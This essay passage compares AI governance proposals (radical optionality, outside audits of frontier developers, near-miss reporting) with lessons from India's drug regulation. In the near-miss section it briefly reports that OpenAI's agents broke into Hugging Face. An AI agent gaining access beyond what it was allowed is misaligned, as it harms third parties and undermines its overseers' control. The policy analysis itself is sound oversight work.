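Winter and Bullock want governments to impose few rules on AI now while building the power and knowledge to regulate it later. They call this radical optionality. It depends on four assumptions:

1. AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
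2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with serious military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The fourth assumption has the best support from India's drug industry, where officials were still trying to hire enough inspectors decades after they knew they needed them.

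Winter and Bullock's proposals would cost developers little. Companies would send sensitive information to the government and publish the rest. Governments would recruit experts, test models and protect employees who report dangers. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, which Winter and Bullock would let grow almost without limit. They reason that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth paying for when so much is at stake.

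Several of these measures match known failures in drug regulation. In 2003 India did not know how many drug factories it had, and a reporting requirement would have provided the number. Hiring inspectors earlier would have reduced the shortage. Better whistleblower protection might have exposed Ranbaxy's fraud sooner, since people in more than one of the company's offices saw signs of it.

California's 2025 law shows how whistleblower protection can be too narrow. According to Winter and Bullock, its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a danger might have to rely on older laws, which protect people who report a legal violation. Winter and Bullock support a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect people who report serious dangers even if the company had broken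 no law.

Radical optionality would have done less about India's main problem, which was that officials rarely punished the violations inspectors found under the existing drug law. Better information would not have changed this if officials did not want to act on it.

One of Winter and Bullock's smaller suggestions, "if-then commitments", addresses this weakness better. These are rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, so lawmakers would decide on the response before they knew which company it would hurt. India's draft rule of November 2026 comes close. It would let officials suspend a drug's licence as soon as the drug failed a critical test, but they could still choose not to act. A stricter version would suspend the licence automatically and make officials explain any decision to restore it.

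Opponents of regulation object that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the risk but reply that most of the measures they propose gather information or hire people. They also argue that an unprepared government may regulate hastily and badly. Their essay appeared in April 2026, two months before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models without a published standard for doing so.

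Governments could also use emergency powers against their political enemies, so Winter and Bullock do not recommend expanding them, and they cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. But without broader powers, a government that knows about a danger may have to ask the legislature for the legal power to stop it. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock use this figure to argue against blocking state AI laws before a federal one exists, but it is also a reason to doubt that federal rules will arrive when a danger becomes clear.

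### Outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checks of developers' safety and security claims by outsiders with deep access to confidential information. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of data or models, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The focus on whole companies would have helped with Ranbaxy. Thakur's staff found the invented data quickly because they could compare records from every region and talk to the people who had made them, while the FDA's inspectors worked plant by plant.

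Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The lowest level matched the best practice of January 2026, and the plan was for the leading companies to reach the second soon. The top two are not yet feasible. Existing audits could therefore catch carelessness, such as a badly isolated test computer, more easily than a determined fraud like Ranbaxy's.

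An AI audit can go out of date within days or weeks because developers constantly change their models. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic reviews with automatic monitoring and new checks after major releases or accidents. Drug factories change more slowly, but a single inspection can still miss a great deal, as it did in December 2004, when the FDA found nothing wrong at Ranbaxy's plant.

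If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Companies might also look for the most lenient one, just as an Indian drug maker that cannot get a licence in one state can try another. Brundage and colleagues suggest several defences:

- auditors must disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine;
- standard contracts make it harder for companies to shop around;
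- people wait for a set period before moving between a developer and an auditor;
- a supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

They also worry that audits could become a formality. India's small drug factories show how this might happen. Gujarat reported that nearly all of its small factories had filed plans to meet the new standard, but a filed plan does not show that a factory has improved.

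India is considering outside auditors for drug factories as well. At their March 2026 meeting, regulators discussed letting approved private bodies do routine audits to make up for limited staff, and referred the idea to a sub-committee. They also sent sub-committees two related proposals, to stop people whose licences had been cancelled from getting new ones and to publish inspectors' recommendations, which India has no system for doing. Without those two changes, a good audit might lead to no lasting penalty and no warning to buyers.

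AI audits need the same support. Winter and Bullock report that some leading developers have asked for compulsory audits, but an auditor that finds a serious fault can do little if no regulator will act on it. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. China's hospitals put similar pressure on generic makers, and India could put it on AI suppliers through its planned list of approved ones. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reports that the year's incidents with AI agents have renewed India's debate over independent testing and binding oversight.

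### Reporting near misses

Governments can require developers to report accidents without first agreeing on what a safe model is. But existing rules fell short in one of the best-known incidents of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident was below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but European rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

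GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses, including those that happen during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would then have to plan repairs, and regulators would check that developers made the repairs and would share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

Neurochem's poisoned glycerine was a near miss of this kind, and other small Indian drug makers learned of it only by word of mouth. A rule like GovAI's would have required someone to warn every syrup maker that bought the same kind of ingredient. It might also have led regulators to replace the test.

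Companies may hide accidents if reporting them brings punishment, so GovAI suggests trying legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. Such protection could go too far and leave victims without compensation. The Indian central bank's committee dealt with this by separating compensation from punishment. A financial company would still pay customers for their losses, but a first failure would not automatically bring the full penalty if the company had followed the safeguards and reported promptly. AI regulators could copy this, with an exception for companies that ignored earlier warnings.

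Regulators also need to study the reports they receive. The FDA did not look for patterns in the complaints about the drugs it had exempted. An AI agency would repeat this mistake if it had a legal right to every incident report but too few experts to study them. Reporting also cannot help much with a dangerous open-weight model, because thousands of people may have copies by the time someone reports an accident.

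### Capture, and rules that never come

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem known as capture. A parliamentary committee accused CDSCO of this in 2012. All three proposals carry the same risk, because the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them.

Britain's AI Security Institute treats hiring researchers from frontier companies as a measure of its performance, according to Winter and Bullock. It could hardly test the models without them, but some may hope to return to better-paid jobs in industry. Making them wait a long time before returning would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also discourage experts from joining the government. Public reports and competing auditors would help, since outsiders could then notice when one auditor was unusually lenient.

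Having so few developers could make regulatory capture worse, because five rich companies can co-ordinate their lobbying more easily than thousands of small drug makers. But they also compete, which gives them a reason to expose each other's faults. Researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models, reported the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that led the government to act.

The greater danger for radical optionality is that preparation never leads to rules. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need becomes clear, but they set no date, and an industry can always dispute whether the need is clear yet. India has been considering a law on drug recalls since 1976. According to *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026), the country's promised paper on AI regulation was supposed to cover safety and limits on harm. It still had not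 appeared a month after its deadline.

A deadline in the law itself would make delay harder. The American drug law of 1962 set a two-year limit for finding evidence that existing products worked. An AI law could require every frontier developer to admit auditors from a fixed date unless lawmakers voted to postpone it. India's health ministry could postpone its factory rules by issuing a notice, whereas supporters of a delay in the EU have to defend it before lawmakers.

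Technical details should stay in regulations that officials can update, since a threshold such as California's $100 million can become useless within a year. Setting a fixed date is risky, because a badly designed rule would also take effect on that date. India's notice of March 2024, which nobody could have followed, would have done more damage if officials had been unable to withdraw it. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting dates only for duties that make sense whatever the next model can do, such as keeping records and reporting accidents.
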